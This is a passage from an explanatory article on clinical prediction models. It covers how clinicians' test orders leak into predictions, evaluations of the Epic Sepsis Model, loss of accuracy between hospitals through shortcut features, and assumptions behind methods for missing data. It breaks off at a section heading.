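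Still, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how such a model could mislead. A doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. But the model has learned to associate the test with death, because patients who get it often die, so it continues to rate the patient as high-risk. The doctor may then order more tests to find the reason for the rating.

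### Does the leak persist in newer models?

Both studies are several years old, and developers now train transformers, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on long patient histories. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* describes one such model, Delphi-2M. Shmatko and colleagues (2025) trained it on the diagnoses of 402,799 volunteers in the UK Biobank research cohort, and it predicts rates of more than 1,000 diseases.

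The diagnoses came from questionnaires, general practices, hospitals and registries, but not every source was available for every volunteer. Delphi-2M's predictions reflect these gaps. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates about ten times higher, on average, in people who already have another hospital record. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the rate is eight times higher. People who have been in hospital are often sicker, so part of the difference is probably real, but Shmatko and colleagues think that some of these associations are artefacts of incomplete data. Such artefacts come more from which institutions' records the researchers received than from a doctor's suspicion of illness.

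Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. They trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which of 162 complications would newly appear in the record within two years. They tried to keep clinicians' suspicion out of the inputs by using only 39 routine measurements, averaging same-day repeats and filling every gap with an estimate. The inputs therefore didn't show which individual tests a doctor had ordered, though they still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

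The full transformer model had a mean AUROC of 0.734. A model given only the number and spacing of measurements reached 0.649, nearly two thirds of the way from guessing (0.5) to the full model. But when the researchers shuffled which measurement went into which input, leaving the amount of testing unchanged, the AUROC fell to 0.57. The transformer therefore relies on the test results, even though the pattern of testing alone is enough to achieve much of its performance.

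Lübberstedt and colleagues also checked whether the model was reacting to tests doctors had ordered to confirm a diagnosis they were about to record. They left out every complication recorded within 90 days of the last laboratory result. The AUROC for death barely changed (0.697 to 0.696), while the AUROC for bacterial infection fell by 0.062. Some of that fall occurred because the exclusion also removed patients with repeated infections.

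Shahin and colleagues prove that a single dataset can't show exactly how much of a model's accuracy comes from orders and how much from results when the decision to test depends on the quantity being tested. Suppose 100 patients have a lactate test with a normal result, and 10 of them die. Another 800 patients have no test, and 32 of them die (4%). If all 800 had normal lactate, then an order raises the risk of death among patients with normal lactate from 4% to 10%. But if 80 of the 800 had high lactate that nobody measured, and 16 of those died, that leaves 16 deaths among 720 untested patients with normal lactate, and the order raises the risk from 2.2% to 10%. The recorded data are identical in both cases. Testing every patient would resolve the ambiguity, because orders would no longer be selective.

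### Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model

A more practical question for a hospital is how well a model predicts before the first order. The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-studied case. Epic released it in 2018 as a form of logistic regression with antibiotics among its inputs, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, with a PPV of 12%. Part of the disagreement over the model's performance was about what counts as sepsis, since Epic's definition used billing codes, as a researcher explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

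That test included every score up to the moment a patient met the criteria for sepsis. By then, doctors had often begun to treat it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) therefore used an earlier cut-off.

1. Find the time at which each patient with sepsis met the criteria.
2. Find the earliest order that suggests a doctor suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues used antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests.
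3. Discard all scores after whichever of these two times came first.
4. Take the highest remaining score for each hospital stay.
5. Compute the AUROC, sensitivity and PPV from those scores.

A patient might have a score of 4 at 9 a.m., below the alert threshold of 6. A doctor orders lactate at 10 a.m. and antibiotics soon afterwards, the score rises to 9, and the patient meets the criteria at 11 a.m. The older method counts this as a success, but the newer one counts it as a miss because the score crossed the threshold only after the doctor had acted.

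Of 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of these sepsis cases, clinicians placed an order before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

On these figures, version 1 was useless as an early warning at this hospital. It's less clear how much of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 was due to leaked suspicion, because earlier predictions are harder for any model when less has happened to the patient. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. That drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, suggests that orders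 account for some of the Epic model's drop but probably not most of it.

Using each patient's highest score can also lower the AUROC, because patients with more scores have more chances of a high one. Suppose a model issues random numbers, and a patient with sepsis has 20 scores before the cut-off while a patient without sepsis has 80 over a whole stay. The patient with sepsis will have the higher maximum in 20% of such pairs, for an AUROC of 0.20. The effect is weaker in practice because real scores are not independent, but an AUROC slightly below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a model ranks patients the wrong way round.

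Results were also poor at two emergency departments in Houston, where Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. Among the 2,253 visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun in half, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### What version 2 changed

Epic's second version, released in 2022, replaced the regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers chose the model's 66 inputs from 900 candidates and trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis. A hospital can also tune the model to its own past patients.

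In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it first. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. To compare the model with clinicians, they used its scores only up to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture of blood or another body fluid.

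| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Alert threshold (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Median warning before the first order (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Sepsis cases excluded in the first hour | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

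The AUROC falls by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the cut-off moves to the doctor's first order. This answers the main criticism of version 1, because most of the new model's ability to rank patients is present before that order. Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met sepsis criteria. That comparison is fairer than comparing 0.80 with the 0.47 from Kamran and colleagues, who used a different definition of sepsis and also counted fluids as a sign of treatment.

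Wong, Currey and colleagues write that the redesign addressed earlier methodological concerns, including the use of antibiotics as predictors, but their article does not list the 66 inputs, so some doubt remains. The model also depends on clinicians ordering a blood count, because its scores in the first hour are unreliable without one. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, and a hospital that relied on the model would have had no usable score for them.

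The definition of sepsis required both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis every doctor missed was counted as not having it, even though an early warning would help such a patient most. The alerts were also live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders for cultures and antibiotics that then confirmed them. Wong, Currey and colleagues think this effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical level and the new alerts replaced older ones.

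The table also shows why a hospital can't copy another's alert threshold. To catch the same 60% of cases, Michigan needs a threshold of 14 and Emory needs 37. At that detection rate, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, which is a heavy alert burden. Epic told the researchers in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations still used version 1, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2.

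### Choices that change the answer

The result depends heavily on which clinical order is used as the cutoff. For version 1, Kamran and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.61 before the first order for fluids but 0.53 before the first blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis. Yang, Jiao and colleagues compare the possible signs that a doctor has recognized the illness. A note that mentions suspected infection is closest to the doctor's thinking, but doctors write such notes late or not at all. Test orders have clear timestamps, though some come from routine screening. Treatment usually starts later, and diagnostic codes may follow by days. Yang, Jiao and colleagues recommend choosing the sign in advance and repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives.

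An analyst also has to decide whether to evaluate a model per patient or per prediction. Tuttle and colleagues did both for version 2, which ran silently and without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. For the per-patient analysis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or in the whole stay if the patient never developed it, and the AUROC was 0.86. For the per-prediction analysis, they went through the stays hour by hour, took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62.

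Length of stay explains part of the difference. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, so they had few chances to get a high score. With the random numbers described above, such short stays would raise the AUROC rather than lower it. Length of stay may also have contributed to the differences between hospitals in Wong, Currey and colleagues' study. The median stay for patients without sepsis was about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, but 17 hours at Michigan and 24 in Oregon. They themselves point to more complex patients at Michigan and Oregon, and to more cases of sepsis that began after admission.

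The hourly analysis is closer to what a doctor experiences when an alert appears, but its results depend on the chosen time window. Wong, Currey and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions and got AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, well above Tuttle and colleagues' 0.62. Local tuning may explain some of the difference. The method may also contribute, because Tuttle and colleagues computed a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and then averaged them.

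Moving the cut-off also changes which patients and scores remain in the test, and how common sepsis is among them. Yang, Jiao and colleagues emphasise that the drop in AUROC therefore does not measure how much suspicion leaked into the model. An early cut-off also does not remove every effect of suspicion from the data, because a worried nurse may take a patient's blood pressure every half hour long before a doctor orders anything, and those readings go into the model.

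Yang, Jiao and colleagues propose an independent reference to support the stronger claim that a model detected a change before clinicians did. Reviewers would read a patient's record as it stood at, for example, 6 a.m. on the third day after pancreatic surgery, without knowing what happened later, and judge whether he had departed from the expected recovery. They would repeat this at successive times. If the model raised its alarm after the change had become recognisable but before the first order, it would have detected the change early. An earlier alarm would be a forecast, which needs a different test. Such expert review is expensive, so they suggest limiting it to a sample of patients.

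### When an echo is still useful

A model that reflects clinicians' suspicion can be useful to someone who doesn't already share it. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest using such models to plan beds and staff, where it doesn't matter whether the forecast comes from blood test results or from doctors' decisions to order the tests.

A model that detects clinicians' suspicion can also alert one clinician to another's concern. For example, the doctor on call may not know that a nurse is checking a patient unusually often. The CONCERN early warning system predicts deterioration from the pattern of nurses' documentation, and researchers have evaluated it in a randomised trial at several sites.

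Researchers can use the pattern of orders to fill gaps in data. An insurance database may show that a patient had a test but not the result. Agniel and colleagues suggest that repeating the test soon afterwards could indicate an abnormal result. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose comparing two models, one trained on clinicians' actions and the other on scans. If the doctor's actions after a lung scan suggest low risk but the image model predicts high risk, either the image model is wrong or the doctor has missed something, and someone should review the case.

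All of these uses require clinicians to keep examining patients and ordering tests as they did when the training data was collected. If a hospital cut back on night-time checks because staff expected the model to catch any deterioration, the model would lose the entries that had made it accurate.

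## Why does accuracy change from one hospital to another?

Hospitals differ in their doctors' ordering habits, the scanners they buy, the referrals they receive, how they use diagnosis codes and which values are missing from their records. A model rarely has these facts as inputs, but they leave traces in images and records that it can use to predict the outcome. At another hospital, the same traces may be related to the outcome differently, which can make the model less accurate.

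The first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which Homer Warner built in 1961, failed on data from other sites, according to *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023). A follow-up study with data from three sites found the same failure and attributed it to local differences in the probabilities that the model relied on.

### A clue that reverses

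Suppose two hospitals each X-ray 1,000 patients, and 100 patients at each hospital have pneumonia. Hospital A uses portable scanners for patients too ill to leave the ward. Hospital B uses them for routine checks after surgery and has a fixed machine in its emergency department.

| | A, portable | A, fixed | B, portable | B, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| With pneumonia | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
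| Share with pneumonia | 30% | 5% | 5% | 30% |

Suppose that at hospitals A and B, a shadow on the lung appears in 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, whichever scanner took the image. A model that uses only the shadow has an AUROC of 0.85 at both hospitals. A model trained at A on the shadow and the scanner type has an AUROC of 0.91 at A but only 0.79 at B, where using the scanner type leads it to raise the predicted risk of the wrong patients.

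The second model uses scanner type as a shortcut. How well scanner type predicts the outcome depends on a hidden variable, which is each hospital's policy on which patients get which machine. A developer with data only from hospital A would choose this model, because it would score higher on every internal test.

### Which changes can recalibration repair?

Recalibration keeps the model but adjusts its predictions to local patients, usually by correcting the calibration intercept and slope. As long as the slope is positive, patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so AUROC does not change. Whether recalibration is enough depends on what differs between the hospitals.

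In covariate shift, the mix of patients' features, P(X), changes, but patients with the same features still have the same risk, P(Y | X). The perfectly calibrated model in the first section's invented table had an AUROC of 0.77 on 700 patients with a risk of 5%, 200 with 20% and 100 with 50%. If a specialist hospital instead sees 100 patients with a risk of 5%, 200 with 20% and 700 with 50%, every predicted risk is still correct and the model needs no recalibration. But the AUROC drops to 0.66, because far more patients have a risk of 50%, and the model gives the same prediction to those with and without the outcome in that group.

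In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with the outcome look the same as before, and so do patients without it. P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) does not. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, while the predicted risks become wrong. If the outcome falls from 10% of patients to 2%, the correct odds for every patient are the old odds multiplied by

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) ≈ 0.18

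so a predicted risk of 30% should be about 7%. Changing the intercept repairs this completely.

The scanner example is harder to fix because P(Y | X) rose for some patients and fell for others, so no single correction works for all of them. Recalibration at B can make the average prediction right, but the AUROC stays at 0.79, and the model still predicts higher risk for patients with portable scans. The hospital has to refit the model or remove the scanner information.

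*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) links these changes to whether a model predicts from the causes of an outcome or from its effects. Prognostic models often predict from causes, such as age and cholesterol, so a different mix of patients should change their AUROC but not their calibration. This holds only if the model was well calibrated to begin with and the new hospital has no kinds of patients that the training data lacked. Diagnostic models often predict a disease from its effects, such as symptoms, so their calibration should change but not their AUROC. If a hidden variable causes both the feature and the outcome, either measure can change. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so how well they predict it depends on the share of patients who smoke.

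He checked part of this against 1,170 published validations of cardiovascular models. The change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the validations involved diagnostic models, and he could not use the data to test the claim about calibration. The theory also implies that a validation in which AUROC and calibration both hold steady at a second hospital may not be a strong test of the model, because the two hospitals' patients were probably too similar.

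*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) tests a model separately on those patients at the new hospital who resemble the patients it was developed on. If the model does well on them but badly overall, the different mix of patients is a likely reason.

Recalibration can also hide a problem. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan et al., 2025) objects to adjusting a model without asking why its predictions are off. One example is the Framingham model of coronary heart disease, which overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women. Researchers recalibrated it by replacing its average risk factors and disease rate with local values, but did not discuss the cause of the error. The cause matters because records can be wrong. If a hospital fails to record a third of its heart attacks, recalibrating to its records will lower the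 predicted risks by about a third, even though its patients are no healthier.

### How researchers found shortcuts in X-ray models

The study that made the problem widely known in imaging is Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. It used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. These are the AUROCs on images that the models had not seen in training:

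| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sources has an AUROC of 0.931 on the mixed test set, but within each hospital it is about as good as the model trained only on that hospital's images. Most of its apparent advantage comes from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the images, gives an AUROC of 0.861 on the mixed set. A separate model recognised the source of more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right.

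Other differences could have contributed, since pneumonia was labeled more liberally at Mount Sinai and most of the images there came from portable scanners. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When pneumonia prevalence was 5% at both Mount Sinai and NIH, the AUROC was 0.739 on the mixed test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on the mixed set and 0.641 in Indiana. This experiment is much better evidence for a shortcut than the first comparison, but the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Performance also fell significantly in only three of the study's five original comparisons between hospitals.

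A model for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a model identified the department from every test image. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, measured how much such information contributed to a hip fracture model. They trained it on 17,587 X-rays, and it reached an AUROC of 0.78. Then they made the test harder by choosing patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures in other ways:

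- When the groups matched on age and sex, the AUROC was 0.76.
- Matching on body mass index, pain and recent falls as well reduced it to 0.67.
- Matching on hospital processes too, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, reduced it to 0.52, which is close to guessing.

The model had apparently learned very little about what a fracture looks like, perhaps partly because only 572 of its training images showed one. Other fracture models don't necessarily have this flaw. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on an earlier hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although they had fewer variables to match on.

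Shortcuts were very easy for COVID-19 models to learn because many developers took images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee recreated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal article 2021), using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 images from NIH. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region.

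DeGrave and colleagues then edited the images. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose about a millionfold for the negative one. When they swapped random patches instead, at most 4 of 1,000 swaps had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds. Simpler models failed in the same way, and so did models tested only on positive patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

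Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) found in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment, can also act as shortcuts, so cropping out the markers would not have been enough.

### Have newer models solved this?

Developers of medical image models now often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on many images that they can adapt to different tasks. For microscope slides of tissue, the laboratory's stain and scanner leave a strong signature. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such models on 2,000 image patches of five cancer types from five centres. A foundation model turns each patch into a list of numbers, so the researchers could look up the 50 patches that the model placed closest to it and calculate

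robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Only the Virchow2 model scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using features from another model, Phikon-v2, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%.

A model can contain information about the centre without relying on it, so de Jong and colleagues also examined the classification errors. When a patch received the wrong cancer type, they checked which centres the similar patches that led to the error came from. If the centre made no difference, 20% would come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the most similar patches did. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises a later analysis by Kömen and colleagues of 20 models, which found that models trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. Standardising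 the stain colours and correcting the models' features did not eliminate the drops in performance between centres.

Models based on health records can also lose accuracy in new settings. *When Validation Fails* (2025) describes a blood pressure model trained on one intensive care database, MIMIC-III, and tested on 1,060 patients from another, eICU. When the model used only features that both databases defined identically, its R², the share of variation it explains, fell from 0.214 to −0.115. A negative value means that predicting the average for everyone would have been more accurate. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that foundation models for health records routinely lose substantial accuracy at new institutions.

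These comparisons change many things at once. Reps, Rijnbeek and Ryan (2025), in *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, tried to separate them with 475 logistic regression models built from seven large databases. The models predicted nine outcomes over the following year, including heart attack, stroke and appendicitis. For each outcome, the researchers varied three choices:

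- The population was everyone in the database on 1 January 2017, everyone with a healthcare visit that year, or everyone with a flu vaccination.
- The outcome definition could be, for example, any diagnosis code for a heart attack, or only a code from a hospital stay.
- The database could be the one used for training or one of the other six.

AUROC was generally stable when the population or the outcome definition changed, but not when the database changed. Calibration was unstable in all three cases, and individual patients' predicted risks could vary widely. The study focused on the 237 models with more than 1,000 outcomes in their training data, so a shortage of outcomes is unlikely to explain the whole result.

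At a hospital, a modest change in who gets a score, or in which codes count as the outcome, may therefore leave the ranking of patients intact but make the predicted percentages wrong. The study can't show which difference between databases causes the problem, because their patients, codes and available predictors all differ. It may also overstate stability within a database, since the same people could appear in more than one population. Reps and colleagues did not try recalibrating, so some of the errors may have been easy to fix.

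### Do the remedies work?

The most direct remedy is to retrain the model on local data. In *CardioMeta* (2026), a model of diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease trained on an American health survey performed much worse on hospital records. Limited retraining on the hospital data recovered much, but not all, of the lost performance. According to the 2026 paper on cohort-anchored models, it is still unknown how similar two hospitals' patients must be for adapting an existing model to work better than training a new one.

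Retraining can also replace one shortcut with another. If hospital B retrains the pneumonia model on its own patients, the AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.91, because the model now uses the fixed scanner as the sign of danger. If B later adopts A's scanner policy, the AUROC falls back to 0.79. For this reason, Lasko and colleagues count the same hospital at a later date as a different site. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* (2023) reports a model whose AUROC was 0.76 on its original test set and 0.67 on a larger, more recent one.

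Multi-site training works well in the invented example. Pooling the two hospitals gives 100 cases of pneumonia among 1,000 portable scans and 100 among 1,000 fixed ones, so the scanner type no longer predicts pneumonia and the model has to rely on the shadow. But this depends on the disease being equally common at both hospitals and on the model being unable to recognise which hospital a scan came from. If it can, it may learn a separate scanner rule for each. In Zech and colleagues' mixed training set, pneumonia was much more common at one hospital than at the other. Their pooled model still had the highest AUROC of the three in Indiana, 0.815, though with so few cases this could be chance. Pooling may have helped while also making the internal result far too optimistic.

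*Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a network trained first on unlabelled X-rays from several sites, then on labelled X-rays from one site to recognise pneumonia. The first stage included no diagnoses, so the network could not learn from it which hospital had more pneumonia. Using X-rays from several sites raised the AUROC at a new site by about 0.095. Lasko and colleagues are more pessimistic about pooling in general. They found that adding a new site's data usually restores accuracy at that site, but accuracy at a third site can still be close to guessing.

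Some developers try to make features invariant across hospitals by penalising a network whenever its features reveal the hospital. In the same 2026 X-ray study, this reduced the site information but improved accuracy only sometimes. It can't work for the COVID-19 datasets in which every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, because removing information about the source would also remove information about the disease. Even when the method works, the model can lose useful information. Dropping the scanner type from the pneumonia model lowers its AUROC at A from 0.91 to 0.85, and Lasko and colleagues fear much larger losses in health records, where unstable patterns may be everywhere.

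Another proposal is to use only causes of the outcome as predictors, on the theory that causal relations are the same everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, tested this on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education and other fields. In every task, models with all available features were more accurate than models with only causal features, both in the original setting and in new ones. The causal models also didn't lose less accuracy when moved to a new setting. A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), points out that the theory's assumptions did not hold, because the relation between some of the causal features and the outcome had changed between settings, while some non-causal features were stable. The results therefore don't refute the theory, but the proposal is still not useful practical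 advice, because a developer with data from one hospital can't check which relations will hold at the next.

A strict rule that a model may use only the causes of a disease would also discard the best evidence for diagnosis. For example, the shadow on a chest X-ray is an effect of pneumonia. The *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one method that keeps only causes and another that also allows effects, and only the second could use the X-ray.

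### Shortcuts that work everywhere

Some shortcuts hold at every hospital, so neither pooled training nor an external test will expose them. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and the drain is visible on later X-rays. An image model can score well by finding drains but miss patients in the emergency department who do not have one yet. In a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a model that detects collapsed lungs had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

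Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812, with a newer model trained on images and medical reports. It is hard to tell how much has improved, because software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. The researchers checked five of those images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". The model was also overconfident, despite its good AUROC.

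Editing the training images is one possible remedy. *RoentMod* (2025) used synthetic changes to chest X-rays to show that many models relied on signs of other diseases when diagnosing a given one. Adding the edited images to the training data removed that shortcut. This method only works if someone first suspects a particular shortcut. Testing separately on patients with and without drains has the same limitation, and it also requires a record of who had a drain.

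## What do methods for missing data assume, and do the assumptions hold at the bedside?

Health records have many gaps. In *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) divided the records of a children's intensive care unit in San Francisco into four-hour windows. Pulse was missing from 0.7% of the windows and the white blood cell count from 77%. Most prediction software needs a number in every field, so developers drop patients with incomplete records, fill the gaps with estimates (imputation), or tell the model which values are missing. Each choice relies on an assumption about why the values are missing.

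### Three mechanisms

The standard classification of missing data goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Suppose lactate is the only item that can be missing. Let L be a patient's lactate level, whether or not anyone measures it, let R = 1 if the record contains it, and let Z be the rest of the patient's record.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(R = 1 | L, Z) = P(R = 1). Every patient has the same chance of a recorded result. For example, a laboratory technician forgets to enter some results, for reasons unrelated to the patients.
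- Missing at random (MAR): P(R = 1 | L, Z) = P(R = 1 | Z). The chance varies, but only with things that are on record. For example, doctors order lactate more often when the recorded blood pressure is low, and consider nothing else.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): P(R = 1 | L, Z) still depends on L. For example, a doctor skips the test because the patient looks well and she expects a normal result. If she is usually right, normal values are missing more often than high ones, even among patients with the same blood pressure.

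When several values can be missing, missing at random (MAR) requires that the probability of each pattern of missing values depend only on the values observed under that pattern. For example, if lactate and creatinine can each be missing, the probability that only lactate is missing may depend on creatinine, but the probability that both are missing cannot depend on either.

Statisticians have used these terms differently. Rubin's 1976 paper doesn't mention MCAR, and its definition of MAR covers only the pattern of gaps that occurred. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) distinguish this definition from a stronger one that covers every pattern that could have occurred. They describe two statisticians who disagreed about a dataset with no gaps. One called it MAR because nothing was missing, and the other said it was not, because a value could have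 gone missing for reasons related to its size. The stronger definition is the relevant one for a method that has to work on repeated samples of patients.

Values in hospital records are probably missing through a mixture of mechanisms. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that reached this conclusion. In that study's data, for example, doctors were less likely to order a white blood cell count for patients who were doing well.

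### Why the data cannot tell MAR from MNAR

Suppose a hospital has these records for 1,000 patients:

| Lactate | Patients | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| High | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Not measured | 700 | 14 (2%) |

The measurements were not missing completely at random (MCAR), because 15% of the patients with a measurement died, compared with 2% of those without. At least two other explanations for the missing measurements fit the data.

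One explanation is that testing was related only to whether a patient would die. Untested patients would then resemble tested patients with the same outcome. Among the tested patients, 65% of those who died and 28% of the survivors had high lactate. Applying these percentages to the 14 deaths and 686 survivors without a test gives about 198 untested patients with high lactate. Under this explanation, the data are missing at random (MAR), because the record shows who died.

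The other explanation is that doctors picked out every patient with high lactate for testing, so all 700 untested patients had normal levels. This is MNAR. The records are identical in both cases, and a larger sample would not help tell them apart.

*A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under mild conditions, exactly one distribution of the complete data satisfies MAR and fits what was observed. An analyst can therefore always find a MAR explanation that the observed data cannot contradict. *Diagnosing missing always at random in multivariate data* (2017) also notes that observed data generally cannot falsify MAR, although analysts can check MCAR. Little's test, a common check for MCAR, cannot separate MAR from MNAR, as *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes.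 Without measuring lactate in some of the 700 patients, an analyst can only vary the assumption and see when the conclusion changes.

Recording more about each patient can make MAR more plausible. If doctors order lactate partly because a nurse is worried, the gaps may be MNAR when the file omits the nurse's concern but MAR when it is included. Mathur and colleagues show that adding every available variable to an imputation, as researchers are often advised to do for this reason, can backfire. Suppose one hidden factor affects both a patient's income and whether a value is missing, and another affects both income and the value itself. Income is then a collider, and adjusting for it can create an association between the value and whether it is missing. In a Stockholm study of changes in sexual identity, they concluded that income should be left out because including it pushed the estimated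 effects towards zero. They recommend using fully recorded variables that causally affect the variables of interest or whether those are missing.

### When missingness depends on the outcome

In the MAR explanation of the lactate records, 46 of the 60 patients who died had a test (77%), compared with 254 of the 940 survivors (27%). The rates differ because doctors can see how ill patients are and test the sicker ones more often, and those patients are also more likely to die.

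The development data record which patients died, so the analyst can compare patients with the same outcome. Within each outcome group, whether lactate was measured is unrelated to its level. At the bedside, nobody knows yet who will die, and without that information a patient's chance of being tested does depend on lactate. Of the 298 patients with high levels, 100 were tested (34%), compared with 200 of the 702 with normal levels (28%). The same process is therefore MAR for the developer and MNAR for the doctor who uses the model. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) calls it "MNAR-Y", where Y is the outcome, although other researchers call it "MAR-Y".

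An imputation equation that uses the outcome may be valid for the training data, but a hospital can't run it for a new patient.

### What each method assumes

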